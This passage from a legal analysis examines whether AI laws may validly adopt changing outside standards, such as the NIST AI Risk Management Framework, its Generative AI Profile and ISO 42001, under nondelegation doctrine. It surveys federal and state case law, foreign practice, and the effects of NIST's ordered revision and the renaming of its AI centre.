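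Congress still refers to private texts that change, and Van Arsdale and Frazier give two examples. The federal definition of a "drug" includes substances recognised in the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference book that a private organisation revises. Judges have been wary of applying this definition literally, and in 1977 a federal appeals court refused to treat high-dose vitamins as drugs merely because the book listed them. The toy safety example is a better model. In 2008 Congress made a standard from ASTM, a private standards organisation, mandatory, along with its future revisions. ASTM must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission of each revision, which becomes law after 180 days unless the commission finds within 90 days that it does not improve safety.

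The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's charge, which can take effect without any action by the agency. That ruling helps answer a possible objection to the toy revision, which also becomes law if the commission takes no action. An agency's power to stop a private text seems to matter more than how often it uses that power.

### The horse-racing authority

The Supreme Court has not yet decided how far a private body may go in enforcing federal rules. In 2020 Congress authorised a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce rules on doping and track safety in thoroughbred racing, with oversight from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC could originally reject the authority's proposals only if they were inconsistent with the 2020 act or existing rules, and in 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that this gave the FTC too little control. That December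 Congress let the FTC change the rules itself, as SCOTUSblog recounts. The Fifth Circuit accepted the change, and the dispute turned to enforcement.

The authority can investigate stables, impose fines and sue in federal court without asking the FTC first. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that these are government powers that a private body may not exercise on its own. The Supreme Court suspended that ruling, then set it aside in June 2025 and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of *Consumers' Research*. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) reissued its decision, concluding that *Consumers' Research* did not affect it. It reasoned that the FTC can reverse a penalty only at the end of the process, by which time the penalty may already be in effect and the trainer may have settled.

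The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court in Cincinnati, had reached the opposite result in December 2025. It held that the FTC's review of penalties was enough, and that the FTC could write rules requiring the authority to get permission before bringing a case. The challengers had to show that the act was invalid in every application, which is hard to do when the FTC could still tighten its supervision.

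Oklahoma and other challengers have asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and the federal government has asked it to review the Fifth Circuit's. The Congressional Research Service reported both requests as pending on 8 September 2026. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, raises another objection on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argues that the directors of a private body with government power must be appointed as federal officers are, which by default requires presidential nomination and Senate consent.

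A federal AI law that only adopted a privately written standard would avoid most of this dispute. The dispute would apply directly if the law let a private auditor investigate and fine developers, though Congress could reduce the legal risk by requiring an agency to approve each penalty before it took effect.

### Future laws of other governments

A military base in Texas is federal land, so Texas criminal law does not apply there on its own. Since 1825 Congress has filled the gaps in federal criminal law by adopting the law of the surrounding state. The early versions were fixed references, which Congress had to renew as states changed their codes. In 1948 it switched to a moving reference, adopting whatever state law was in force on the day of the offence.

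In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), federal prosecutors charged a man with sex crimes on a Texas air force base under a state statute from 1950. Congress had last voted in 1948 on the federal law that applies state criminal law on such bases. The Supreme Court upheld the charge by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that Congress could have re-enacted the federal law every year, or every day, to pick up each change in state law, so it could also adopt all future changes at once. The majority described the federal law as Congress's own continuing adoption of laws that the states had made for themselves. Congress had made the main policy choice, that people on a base should live under the same criminal law as their neighbours, and it could override any state law it disliked.

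Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, answered that nobody in Congress had considered the Texas statute. He accepted that Congress may adopt a state law that already exists. But if Congress also adopted future state laws, he warned, a state could pass a law segregating buses and it would become federal law on every base in that state. He thought the convenience of not having to vote did not answer a constitutional objection.

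Alone, the *Sharpnack* majority's argument about daily re-enactment would justify too much, because Congress could also re-enact an ISO standard every day and ISO would still be private. The better limit on *Sharpnack* is that the states wrote their laws for their own people. Texas legislators who pass a harsh criminal law have to answer to the Texans who live under it, and that political check also protects federal defendants. Neither ISO nor NIST answers to voters in this way.

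The case therefore firmly supports a federal clause requiring AI companies on federal land to follow the surrounding state's AI law, including any later amendments. It also gives some support to adopting foreign rules. Federal appeals courts have upheld the Lacey Act, which Larkin criticises for enforcing other countries' wildlife laws, against claims that it delegates power to foreign governments. A federal version of the Illinois bill, which accepts EU safety requirements, would be even easier to defend because companies would choose whether to use them.

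### Fair notice

A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they please. Courts apply this rule strictly to criminal laws and limits on speech, and more leniently to civil rules for businesses, which can hire lawyers and ask the regulator for guidance before they act.

*Connally v. General Construction* (1926) is the nearest precedent for a law that relies on an industry's practice instead of a document. Oklahoma made it a crime for contractors on public works to pay less than the "current rate" of daily wages "in the locality". Employers paid several rates, and nobody could tell how far a locality extended. The Supreme Court struck the law down because people had to guess at its meaning.

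The phrase "industry-consensus best practices", which California and several of the 2026 state bills use, has a similar weakness. If five of the eight companies building frontier models let outsiders test a model before release, that may or may not be a consensus, and the answer could change if one company stopped the next year, even if nobody published anything. But federal workplace law also depends on an industry's knowledge, since it requires employers to remove "recognized hazards". Courts have upheld that duty by asking what a reasonable employer in the same industry would have recognised, and a large AI developer knows its industry at least as well as firms already subject to the duty, such as roofers, know theirs.

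The result is likely to depend on how the law uses the phrase. California requires a large developer to describe its approach to these practices, so a company can comply by naming the ones it accepts. The bills that make companies build the practices into their safety plans are more open to challenge. A state could probably punish a developer for skipping a test that all its rivals run, because the developer could hardly claim not to know about it. The state would have trouble if only five of eight rivals ran the test.

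A moving reference to a real document avoids this problem. But if a court applied a new edition to earlier conduct, the company would have a strong argument that it lacked notice, and in a criminal case the Constitution's ban on retroactive punishment would also apply.

### Powers that an agency infers

Even when the Constitution allows Congress to delegate a power, a court can find that Congress didn't do so. *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a 2010 rule in which the Energy Department defined "small electric motors" as motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that motors above one horsepower weren't small, but a court deferred to the department in 2011. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself which definition was better.

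In her dissent in *Loper Bright*, Justice Kagan predicted that courts would "play a commanding role" in deciding how the law constrains AI. The article argues that she overstated the point, since Congress can still expressly authorise agencies to define terms, but Congress then has to foresee which terms will need defining. For example, an agency with power to change a threshold measured in training operations may have no power to count the computation a model uses to answer questions.

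The major questions doctrine also requires an agency to point to clear authorisation from Congress when it claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it rejected the EPA's claim that an old provision of the Clean Air Act allowed the agency to push electricity generation away from coal. Van Arsdale and Frazier think an agency's definition of frontier AI could plausibly count as a major question if Congress had not authorised it.

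### Three federal clauses

Consider three clauses that Congress might write:

- "A frontier developer shall comply with the most recent version of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework."
- "A frontier developer shall comply with the most recent version of ISO/IEC 42001."
- "A frontier model is a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with another number that the Secretary of Commerce sets by rule so that the term covers models that pose a serious risk to public safety."

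The NIST clause would probably survive a delegation challenge. NIST is a federal agency, and in the 2020 act Congress told it what the framework should address, including safety, privacy, security and bias. Courts have accepted vaguer instructions. A company would have a stronger argument that the clause gives too little notice of what it requires, since nobody can say when a company has "complied" with voluntary advice. Judges might uphold the clause but allow penalties only against companies that ignored the framework altogether.

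The NIST clause also raises a procedural problem, because NIST publishes the framework as guidance, without the formal procedure that federal agencies normally have to follow for binding rules. Once a new edition became binding, a company could sue on that ground. Congress could prevent this by requiring the procedure for each new edition, which would slow updates, or by exempting NIST from it.

The ISO clause is the most likely of the three to fail. ISO is private, and no federal agency could approve, change or reject its next edition before companies had to follow it. A small developer could also repeat the complaint in *Carter Coal* if its larger rivals' employees had helped draft the text. The government would cite the railway drawbar case and the Pharmacopoeia, but neither involved a private body with continuing power to rewrite a whole industry's duties. A court that wanted to save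 the clause might limit it to the edition that existed when Congress voted, which Congress may certainly adopt. Congress could keep the updates by copying the toy safety law and giving the Commerce Department time to reject each revision.

The ISO clause gives developers better notice than the NIST clause, even though they have to buy the ISO standard to read it. Independent auditors already certify companies against ISO 42001, so a developer can find out whether it meets the standard.

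The threshold clause would probably stand and would be the hardest to attack. Congress expressly gave the Secretary power to change the number, which answers objections based on *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine. The clause's purpose, to cover models that pose a serious risk, gives the Secretary at least as much guidance as the EPA had in *Whitman*. Developers can check their training totals against the number. Even under Gorsuch's approach in *Gundy*, the government could argue that Congress made the policy choice and left the Secretary to find the facts.

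The Secretary's individual decisions would still be open to challenge. If a new Secretary cut the threshold to 10^22, the definition would cover models weaker than the original GPT-3, and a court could find that the rule no longer served the purpose Congress had stated. A statute that only let the Secretary "adjust the threshold as appropriate" would probably also pass the intelligible principle test, but it would give developers far fewer grounds for challenging a change.

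## What state constitutions and other countries allow

Congress has not passed a general AI law, so most of the reference clauses that already bind or protect AI companies are in state statutes. The federal nondelegation doctrine doesn't apply to state statutes, and each state's highest court decides how much lawmaking power its legislature may hand over. Some of these courts have struck down clauses that a federal court would probably have upheld.

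Scholars disagree about how strict the states are. *Nondelegation in the States* (Silver 2022) calls state law the greatest source of American nondelegation law and says scholars have largely ignored it. *The Myth of the State Nondelegation Doctrines* (Postell 2021) finds that the doctrine is not very robust in practice. The disagreement may partly reflect a focus on different kinds of delegation. State courts usually let a legislature give broad powers to the state's own agencies. The Texas Supreme Court's *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation, Inc. v. Lewellen* (1997) lists more than a dozen Texas decisions of that kind, but adds that state courts have often struck down delegations to private bodies. Many state courts are just as wary of delegations to another government. Nearly every outside standard in an AI law comes from a private body or another government.

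### The rule against adopting future versions

Under the usual state rule, a legislature may adopt an outside text as it exists at the time of the vote, but not versions that someone else writes later. Boyd's survey of the subject, *Looking Glass Law* (2008), explains that courts became concerned because incorporation by reference began as a way to save space and became a way to adopt other governments' future legislation. Cal Corporate Law's *Why Incorporation May Be Unconstitutional* (2013) quotes the passage.

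The South Dakota Supreme Court said in 1970 that a state legislature can't adopt future changes to federal law. The defendant was charged over LSD, which the state's drug law didn't list, so the charge depended on federal regulations, and the state law defined the federal act to include "all amendments". Florida's highest court took the same view in another drug case, *Freimuth v. State* (1972). New York's highest court had struck down a similar law in *Darweger v. Staats* (1935). That law, passed in 1933, turned the codes that industries wrote under the federal National Industrial Recovery Act into state law, with criminal penalties, as soon as someone filed them in Albany.

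The Supreme Court of Oklahoma gave the fullest reasons in *City of Oklahoma City v. State ex rel. Oklahoma Dept. of Labor* (1995). Builders of public works had to pay workers the prevailing local wage, which the state's elected labor commissioner determined until 1981. The legislature then told the commissioner to adopt whatever figure the US Department of Labor had set. When the figures jumped at the end of 1994, Oklahoma City asked the commissioner to check them, and she replied that she had no power to do so.

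The court objected that the legislature had given the federal department no standards to follow, that federal officials were less answerable to Oklahomans than an elected commissioner, and that nobody could challenge a figure in any Oklahoma forum. Of the 31 states with such laws, only Oklahoma relied on the federal figure alone. All three objections would apply to an Oklahoma law that made AI developers follow the latest NIST framework. NIST's status as a federal agency makes the reference safe in a federal case, but in a state case it makes NIST an outside body.

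### One medical guide in three courts

The American Medical Association, a private body, publishes a guide for rating a person's impairment from an injury as a percentage. Many states use it to decide injured workers' benefits. Pennsylvania's statute required doctors to use "the most recent edition", which is almost the same wording as in the Texas AI act.

Mary Ann Protz, who worked for a Pennsylvania school district, hurt her knee in 2007. A doctor using the sixth edition of the American Medical Association (AMA) impairment guides rated her 10% impaired. Because the rating was below 50%, her employer could limit her remaining benefits to 500 weeks. The fourth edition was current when the legislature passed the law in 1996, and the AMA had since replaced it twice. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the legislature could adopt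 an existing edition but could not adopt later ones "sight unseen" without criteria to restrain the AMA.

The court considered what the clause allowed the AMA to do. The association could raise ratings until nearly everyone passed 50%, or lower them until almost nobody did. It could revise the guide every ten years or every ten weeks. The court had no reason to think that the AMA had abused its position, but said that this did not make the delegation valid. It also doubted that a legislature could give the AMA instructions at all, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to tell a private organisation what to publish. On that reasoning, a state that wants to name future editions of a private text needs its own check on each new edition before it becomes law, and adding guidance for the author is not enough.

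Justice Baer wrote in his dissent, *Protz, M. v. WCAB (Derry SD)* (2017), that the legislature had made the policy choice itself by deciding that doctors should use current medicine. He also feared for the many other Pennsylvania statutes that rely on up-to-date outside standards. The majority called this argument a tautology, since it would let a legislature delegate anything by deciding to delegate. That answer is not fully convincing, because a legislature that chooses current medicine has decided something and can change its mind. The majority's stronger point was that an impairment rating depends on value judgments as well as medicine. An AI risk framework also depends on value judgments, probably more so, because writing one requires deciding which harms count and what a fair system looks like.

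The Supreme Court of New Mexico had upheld a nearly identical clause 21 years earlier, in *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hosp* (1996). It found no delegation at all, because the AMA was a recognised expert body that wrote the guide for its own purposes, a legislature could hardly write such a guide itself, and doctors kept some discretion in applying it.

In *Jesus Gutierrez v. ICA/Masterson* (2011), the Arizona Supreme Court considered a rule that referred to the "most recent edition" of a guide for rating impairments. Gutierrez's back injury counted as a 5% impairment under the fifth edition and as nothing under the sixth. The court held that the phrase meant the latest edition, so he got nothing. It found no improper delegation, but only because the rule did not bind doctors: they "should" use the guide "if applicable". The result might have been different if the rule had been mandatory, because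 an earlier Arizona decision had barred the legislature from adopting future federal law.

Pennsylvania's legislature repaired its law in October 2018 by naming the sixth edition, and a state court upheld the repair in 2019, according to WorkCompWriter (2019). Kansas had avoided the problem by naming the same edition for injuries after 1 January 2015, according to LexisNexis' *Workers Compensation Emerging Issues Analysis* (2017). Although a fixed reference ensures that legislators can read the text, lawyers for Kansas workers still complained, because the sixth edition gives many injuries lower ratings than the fourth.

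A federal statute on injured dockworkers also refers to the "most recent" version of the same guide. A federal review board considered *Protz* and still upheld the clause, according to LexisNexis' *BRB Says LHWCA's Use of Most Recent Version of AMA Guides*.

### When courts accept a moving reference

Courts that follow the usual rule make exceptions, and New Mexico's opinion lists many of them. The most useful one for AI law covers texts that matter independently of the statute. Maine could require pharmacists to have a degree from a school accredited by a private council, because the council accredited schools for many reasons unrelated to Maine's law. Wisconsin could define "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia as revised, partly because its compilers weren't writing for Wisconsin.

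NIST's framework fits this exception well today, since NIST wrote it as voluntary advice for organisations everywhere, but it fits less well as more laws name it. By 2008, according to the sixth edition of the AMA guide, 44 states required or recommended the guide for measuring impairment in injury claims, and a court could fairly doubt that the AMA was still writing it without regard to how the law would use it. If NIST started to revise its framework with state penalties in mind, a state would have more trouble arguing that the text had a purpose independent of state law.

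Courts also allow laws to refer to facts that somebody else produces. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the California Supreme Court considered a proposed ordinance that would have required the city of Alhambra to pay its firefighters at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. The court found no unlawful delegation because Alhambra itself would have chosen the policy of parity, and Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay firefighters. Cal Corporate Law wrote in 2013 that no California court had approved the adoption of future texts. That claim is hard to reconcile with *Kugler* unless Los Angeles's pay scales count as facts rather than texts.

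Oklahoma's court has been less clear about what counts as a fact. A 2024 ballot proposal would have tied the state's minimum wage, from 2030, to a price index that the US Department of Labor publishes. The Supreme Court of Oklahoma let the proposal go ahead in *State Chamber of Oklahoma v. Cobbs* (2024), a short order that did not mention the 1995 decision. Chief Justice Kane, dissenting, could not tell whether the majority had overruled that decision or distinguished it. Voters rejected the measure in June 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Oklahoma Voters Reject Measure to Raise State's Minimum Wage* (2026) reported, so the court never had to explain its order.

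Georgia's restriction on goods from foreign adversaries depends on a list that records federal officials' decisions, and those officials can change it for diplomatic reasons. Georgia could argue that being on the list is a fact, like a wage rate, but the comparison is weaker than it is for a price index, which measures prices.

Safeguards can also keep a clause from being struck down. In the 1995 case the Oklahoma court contrasted its own state's law with Connecticut's, which let the state labor commissioner either hold a hearing or adopt the federal wage figure, and with Oregon's, which used the federal figure only where local data were missing. Nobody had challenged either law. Rossi, who has studied how states adopt federal law, opposes a flat ban on adopting future versions and would rather rely on a state agency that is accountable for each adoption and on courts that can reject an arbitrary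 one. California's arrangement for incident reports already works this way, because a state office designates each federal text, but the Texas defence does not.

### Reading a moving reference as a fixed one

Judges prefer a reading that saves a statute, so a court that doubts that a moving reference is constitutional sometimes holds that the legislature meant only the version of the outside text in force when it voted. Florida's court did this in *Freimuth*. Anyone who relied on the statute's ordinary meaning may then have followed the wrong version.

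If NIST replaces the Generative AI Profile in 2027, a company might rebuild its internal review around the new edition. If the state sues in 2029 and the court decides that "most recent version" can only mean the July 2024 Profile, the company may have no defence, even though it did what the statute appears to ask. It could argue that the two editions overlap enough for "substantial" compliance. In Texas it could also argue that the new Profile is itself "another" recognised framework, and allowing that argument may be the most valuable thing about those words. In a state that named only the NIST text, the company would be left with an appeal to fairness.

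Courts can limit the effects of striking down a law. After the Oklahoma court struck down the wage law, the attorney general warned that the decision would affect hundreds of workers' claims. On rehearing, the court protected wage clauses in contracts that builders had signed before its decision. It was not obliged to do this, and it refused to settle the workers' individual claims in advance.

Whether a court can save a law by reading its reference as fixed also depends on the wording. In *Protz*, a lower court had sent the case back with orders to use the fourth edition. The state's highest court refused to read the clause that way, because it "beggars belief" that legislators would write "most recent edition" when they meant the fourth, and because other sections of the same act named the fourth edition expressly. A "fifty per centum" impairment had no meaning without the guide, so the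 court struck down the whole section, and employers had no rating procedure until the legislature fixed the law sixteen months later. Stating clearly that a reference will change therefore makes a law harder for a strict court to save.

Florida complies with the rule by adopting the federal tax code for its corporate income tax as of a set date. In most years, the legislature passes a short bill to move that date forward.

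### New York's rule about reprinting

The text of New York's constitution goes further. Article III, section 16 forbids an act from incorporating an existing law "except by inserting it in such act", which seems to rule out even a fixed reference. Courts read the section narrowly, as a way to keep legislators from voting for provisions they have never seen, and they allow many ordinary cross-references. The section also refers to existing "law", and a NIST guide isn't a law, so a reference to NIST is more likely to face the *Darweger* objection than one based on section 16.

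In 1959 New Yorkers added a clause to their constitution, article III, section 22, that lets the state's income tax follow federal tax law "as the same may be or become effective at any time". The clause suggests that lawmakers thought a state law needed special permission to follow federal law as it changes. It covers only income taxes. New York's frontier AI law avoids this problem when it accepts federal incident-reporting rules, because a state office has to designate each one.

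### The Texas defence under the Texas test

The *Boll Weevil* case arose from a 1993 law that let cotton growers create a private foundation to wipe out the boll weevil, a beetle that was costing the state about $20 million of cotton a year. The foundation could charge growers, enter their land and have nonpayers' crops destroyed. Growers in the Lower Rio Grande Valley voted to leave within 21 months, but the foundation kept billing them to pay off $9 million of debt. The Texas Supreme Court struck the law down and listed eight questions for judging any delegation to a private body.

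The eight questions apply to private bodies. NIST is a federal agency, so they matter only for the part of the Texas AI defence that accepts other recognised frameworks, such as ISO 42001.

| Question | Boll weevil foundation, as the court saw it | ISO 42001 in the Texas AI defence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the state review its actions? | Only in part: against | No state body reviews a new edition: against |
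| Do those affected have a say? | Growers voted: in favour | Companies can take part in drafting; people harmed by AI seldom do: unclear |
| Does it only write rules? | No, it also applied them to individual growers: against | Yes, a court applies them: in favour |
| Does it have a financial interest? | Yes: against | ISO sells the text, and AI companies employ many of its experts: against |
| Can it define or punish crimes? | Yes, but the court could sever that power: not counted | No: in favour |
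| Is the power narrow? | Narrow subject, no limit on cost or duration: unclear | One route to one defence, but with no end date: mostly in favour |
| Is it expert? | No assurance of that: against, but excused | Yes: in favour |
| Did the legislature guide it? | Very little: against | Only by requiring that the framework be "recognized": against |

A delegation can fail some questions and still be upheld, and the court said that judges should use the doctrine sparingly. ISO does badly on three questions and well on at least three, so the clause would probably be upheld. The court also mentioned in passing, with approval, that states adopt "existing or future versions" of the National Electrical Code.

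In *KP-0133*, a formal opinion, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton explains that a court first asks whether the legislature has delegated any power. The legislature has done so if, for example, a private body sets public policy or supplies the details of the law. Texas could argue that ISO does neither, because it wrote ISO 42001 for customers around the world. A challenger would answer that ISO does supply the details of a Texas defence.

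The Texas Supreme Court applied its 1997 test in *FM Properties Operating Co. v. City of Austin* (2000), striking down a law that let some landowners outside city limits set up their own water quality zones. Greg Abbott, who signed the AI act as governor in 2025, was then a justice on the court and dissented. But *Delegations to Private Entities*, a study of the later cases, concludes that early fears about the test were probably overstated, and that the legislature quickly amended the boll weevil law so that the programme could continue.

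The NIST half of the clause is harder to classify. Texas courts ask whether the legislature gave a public body "reasonable standards" to guide it, but they developed that test for agencies the legislature controls. Texas gave NIST no standards and couldn't have enforced any. A challenger could use Oklahoma's reasoning, and the only obvious answer is that the defence is optional.

No Texas company has to follow the Profile, which makes the clause much easier to defend than a duty to comply. But in Arizona the doctor making the decision was free to ignore the guide, while a Texas judge is not free to ignore the Profile. If a company meets the clause's conditions, the statute bars liability, however weak NIST has made the new edition. So a defence can still shift power from the state to NIST, in the form of a power to excuse companies from liability.

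The attorney general is therefore the most likely person to raise the objection, in a case where the defendant relies on a lax new edition. If the court agreed, it could delete the words "the most recent version of" and the sentence would still make sense. That kind of deletion was impossible in Pennsylvania.

### Challenges to state AI laws so far

No court appears to have ruled on a nondelegation challenge to a state AI law. Companies have mostly relied on federal claims. x.AI sued over Colorado's 2024 act on grounds including free speech and vagueness. Colorado's replacement act doesn't refer to NIST or ISO, so that dispute is unlikely to produce a ruling on such references. x.AI has also sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, claiming that the law is vague and violates the company's speech and property rights. In March 2026 a federal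 judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

These vagueness claims concern the legislatures' own words, not an outside standard. Colorado's original defence would have been a better test case for delegation because it named the latest NIST framework. Under the disclosure laws in California and New York, a company that follows an ISO standard would have a weak argument that ISO has made law, because the company chose the standard itself.

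### Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom

Other countries mostly use statutes to settle whether a law can refer to outside standards that change. Their legislatures can generally delegate more freely than American ones, so the main concern is what a minister or agency may do with delegated power.

Since 2015, section 18.1 of Canada's Statutory Instruments Act has let anyone with power to make federal regulations adopt an outside document, including one from a private body, either as it stands on a particular date or "as it is amended from time to time". Regulators can generally adopt a document they wrote themselves only in a dated version and only for incidental detail, because otherwise they could rewrite their own regulations without going through the regulatory process. They must also keep the adopted text accessible, and nobody can be punished for breaking a text that was not accessible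 at the time.

Under section 14 of Australia's Legislation Act 2003, a regulation can follow Acts of Parliament as they change, but it can adopt other documents only as they exist when the regulation takes effect, unless the Act that authorises it shows a contrary intention. An Australian minister would therefore need Parliament's permission to make a rule that tracks each edition of ISO 42001, while a Canadian minister would already have it. Australian Acts often give that permission, so the main effect of the default is that someone has to ask for it in a bill that Parliament debates.

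The United Kingdom has no constitutional limit of this kind, because Parliament can delegate as it likes. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gives ministers wide power to make product rules. These can treat a product as meeting British requirements if it meets specified EU ones, and can keep pace as the EU changes them. A House of Lords committee had objected that the bill left nearly all the policy to ministers. Ministers can also stop recognizing an EU rule, so a UK official still decides whether it counts in domestic law, though a court could not easily overrule that decision.

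### Germany and the special case of crime

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court enforces constitutional limits on moving references but doesn't ban them outright. It asks whether the legislature has given up control over the content of its own law, and it judges more strictly where basic rights are at stake.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court is strictest about crime, because the constitution requires that a statute define an offence before anyone commits it. In 2016 the court struck down a penalty in the country's beef-labelling law. The statute punished breaches of EU rules but let a ministry specify by regulation which breaches counted, so the legislature had not decided what was criminal. In 2020 the court upheld a similar technique in food law because it found that the statute defined enough of the offence. Under this approach, a lawmaker who wanted to punish developers for breaking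 a changing AI standard would have to describe the forbidden conduct in the statute and leave only technical detail to the standard.

German law can also stay current without naming any document. The Atomic Energy Act requires operators to take the precautions that the "state of science and technology" demands. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld that phrase in its 1978 *Kalkar* decision, reasoning that a fixed rule would protect people less well as knowledge improved. Regulators and judges use published standards as evidence of what the phrase requires, but no standards body can change the law by issuing a new edition. An operator can therefore follow every published standard and still fall short of the legal requirement because scientific knowledge has advanced.

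## When the outside standard changes direction, and who answers for it

Even if a court upholds a moving reference, lawmakers can end up with a text they would not have chosen. On 22 June 2025, Governor Abbott signed the Texas AI act, which gives a defence to companies that follow the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile. A month later, the White House ordered NIST to rewrite the framework on which the Profile is based.

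### Four kinds of drift

| What changes | How it shows itself | Who tends to notice first |
|---|---|---|
| The author revises the text | A new edition, often after a public draft | Compliance staff, and the consultants who advise them |
| The author withdraws the text, or the government abolishes or renames the author | A dead link, or a name in the statute that matches nothing | Whoever next looks the text up, often a lawyer in a dispute |
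| Technology moves while the text stays the same | Products and harms that the text doesn't cover | Engineers, then the people harmed |
| The author's purpose changes | New leaders, budgets and mission statements, sometimes years before a new edition | The author's own staff, and the trade press |

Legislators are rarely the first to learn that an outside standard has changed. They come closest with revisions, because publishers announce new editions and someone who dislikes one may call them.

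NIST was the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, when Congress provided that references to the bureau in other federal laws would mean the new institute. That did not change the state statutes that named the bureau. The order of September 2026 that renamed AI "super intelligence" has created a similar problem. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. However, it has changed NIST's catalogue. The institute's guide to attacks on machine learning was numbered AI 100-2 in its 2025 edition, and the draft of the next edition, which NIST (2026) released in November, is SP 2400-102. If the Generative AI Profile were also renumbered, a law that identified it only as AI 600-1 could become outdated.

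Compute thresholds are the familiar example of technology outpacing a fixed text, but the AI RMF has the same problem. *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (2024), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, points out that NIST released the framework's first draft in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and that the final version mentions generative AI twice in 42 pages.

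A change of purpose is the hardest kind to notice, because the text may stay the same for years. For example, officials who leave a company off an adversary list to help trade talks change the list's purpose but not its legal test.

### The order to revise the AI RMF

The White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended more than 90 actions, on 23 July 2025. Over 25 of them named NIST, including one to revise the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" (DEI) and climate change. The plan set no deadline. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that NIST needed "to go back to basics" on AI standards instead of evaluating safety, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*.

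Eight months later, in slides for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) still listed a revised AI RMF among the resources it would produce "to advance Administration priorities". In early December 2026, the institute's website still described the revision as in progress. NIST's list of recent AI news included a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, open for comment until February 2027, but no revised framework or draft of one.

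NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) remains in place, under a notice that describes the White House's instruction. It still says that responsible AI should be "equitable and accountable" and counts harm to the environment and the planet among the risks of AI. One of its categories calls for organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when they manage AI risk, and another item calls for them to assess the environmental impact of training models.

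NIST could carry out the instruction quickly by deleting a few phrases and one category, or use it to rewrite the whole document. The deletions alone would change little of what a company does. But misinformation is a larger subject in the Generative AI Profile than in the framework. One of the Profile's twelve risks is "information integrity", which covers false and misleading content, and another is environmental impact. The Action Plan named only the AI RMF, so NIST might leave the Profile alone or might decide that it has to match.

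### What a revision would do to the laws that refer to it

If NIST revises the AI RMF but not the Profile, the Texas defence barely changes, because Texas law names the Profile. But the Profile arranges its suggested actions under the AI RMF's numbered categories, so a company following it could be directed to a category that no longer exists.

If NIST also cuts the Profile, the new edition becomes the Texas test on the day of publication. A company that had met the old edition would almost certainly meet a shorter one, so it would need no time to adjust. The state would be worse off, because a company could skip the deleted precautions and still qualify. The Pentagon had the opposite problem with SP 800-171, because the new edition threatened contractors with more work. Thousands of contractors complained, so nobody had to look for that problem, but a company has no reason to complain when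 its defence becomes easier.

The deletions could matter most under the Texas act's ban on intentional discrimination. The Action Plan mentions references to DEI but not advice on testing for bias, and the 2020 act requires the framework to address fairness and bias. A cautious revision would therefore keep the advice on testing. If a broader revision dropped it, a company could substantially comply with the Profile without ever having checked its system for the discrimination that the Texas act prohibits.

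Laws with looser references would change less. Operators of critical infrastructure in Montana, for example, could consider the new edition and keep their old precautions. A law with a fixed reference to the 2023 framework would not change at all, but people complying with it would be following a text that NIST no longer endorsed.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in late 2023 to work on the risks that advanced AI poses to national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since the September 2026 order it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

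The centre's mission changed along with its original name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now describes the centre as industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. It is meant to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and individual rights are no longer listed. The centre must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is odd because those governments might want to use its tests.

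Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group concerned about AI risk, praised the change's focus on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation, and asked lawmakers to give the centre enough money and authority. The centre has continued testing, and in 2026 it assessed open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai.

The centre's independence looks weaker. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months in the post, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). In September, the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, removed references to the dangers of political interference from its scientific integrity policy, as McKenzie (2026) reported in *Science Agencies Pull ‘Political Interference’ Protections From Scientific Integrity Policies*. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials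 to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory writes the AI RMF, not CAISI, so a state that names the framework has not been relying on the renamed centre. The change matters more for proposals like Maldonado's, in which the centre would define "frontier model" for the whole country. A state that had adopted such a definition in 2024 would have been trusting a safety institute. By the end of 2026 the same clause would point to an office that the White House helps to run, though the definition itself might not have changed.

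### The same complaint in 2024

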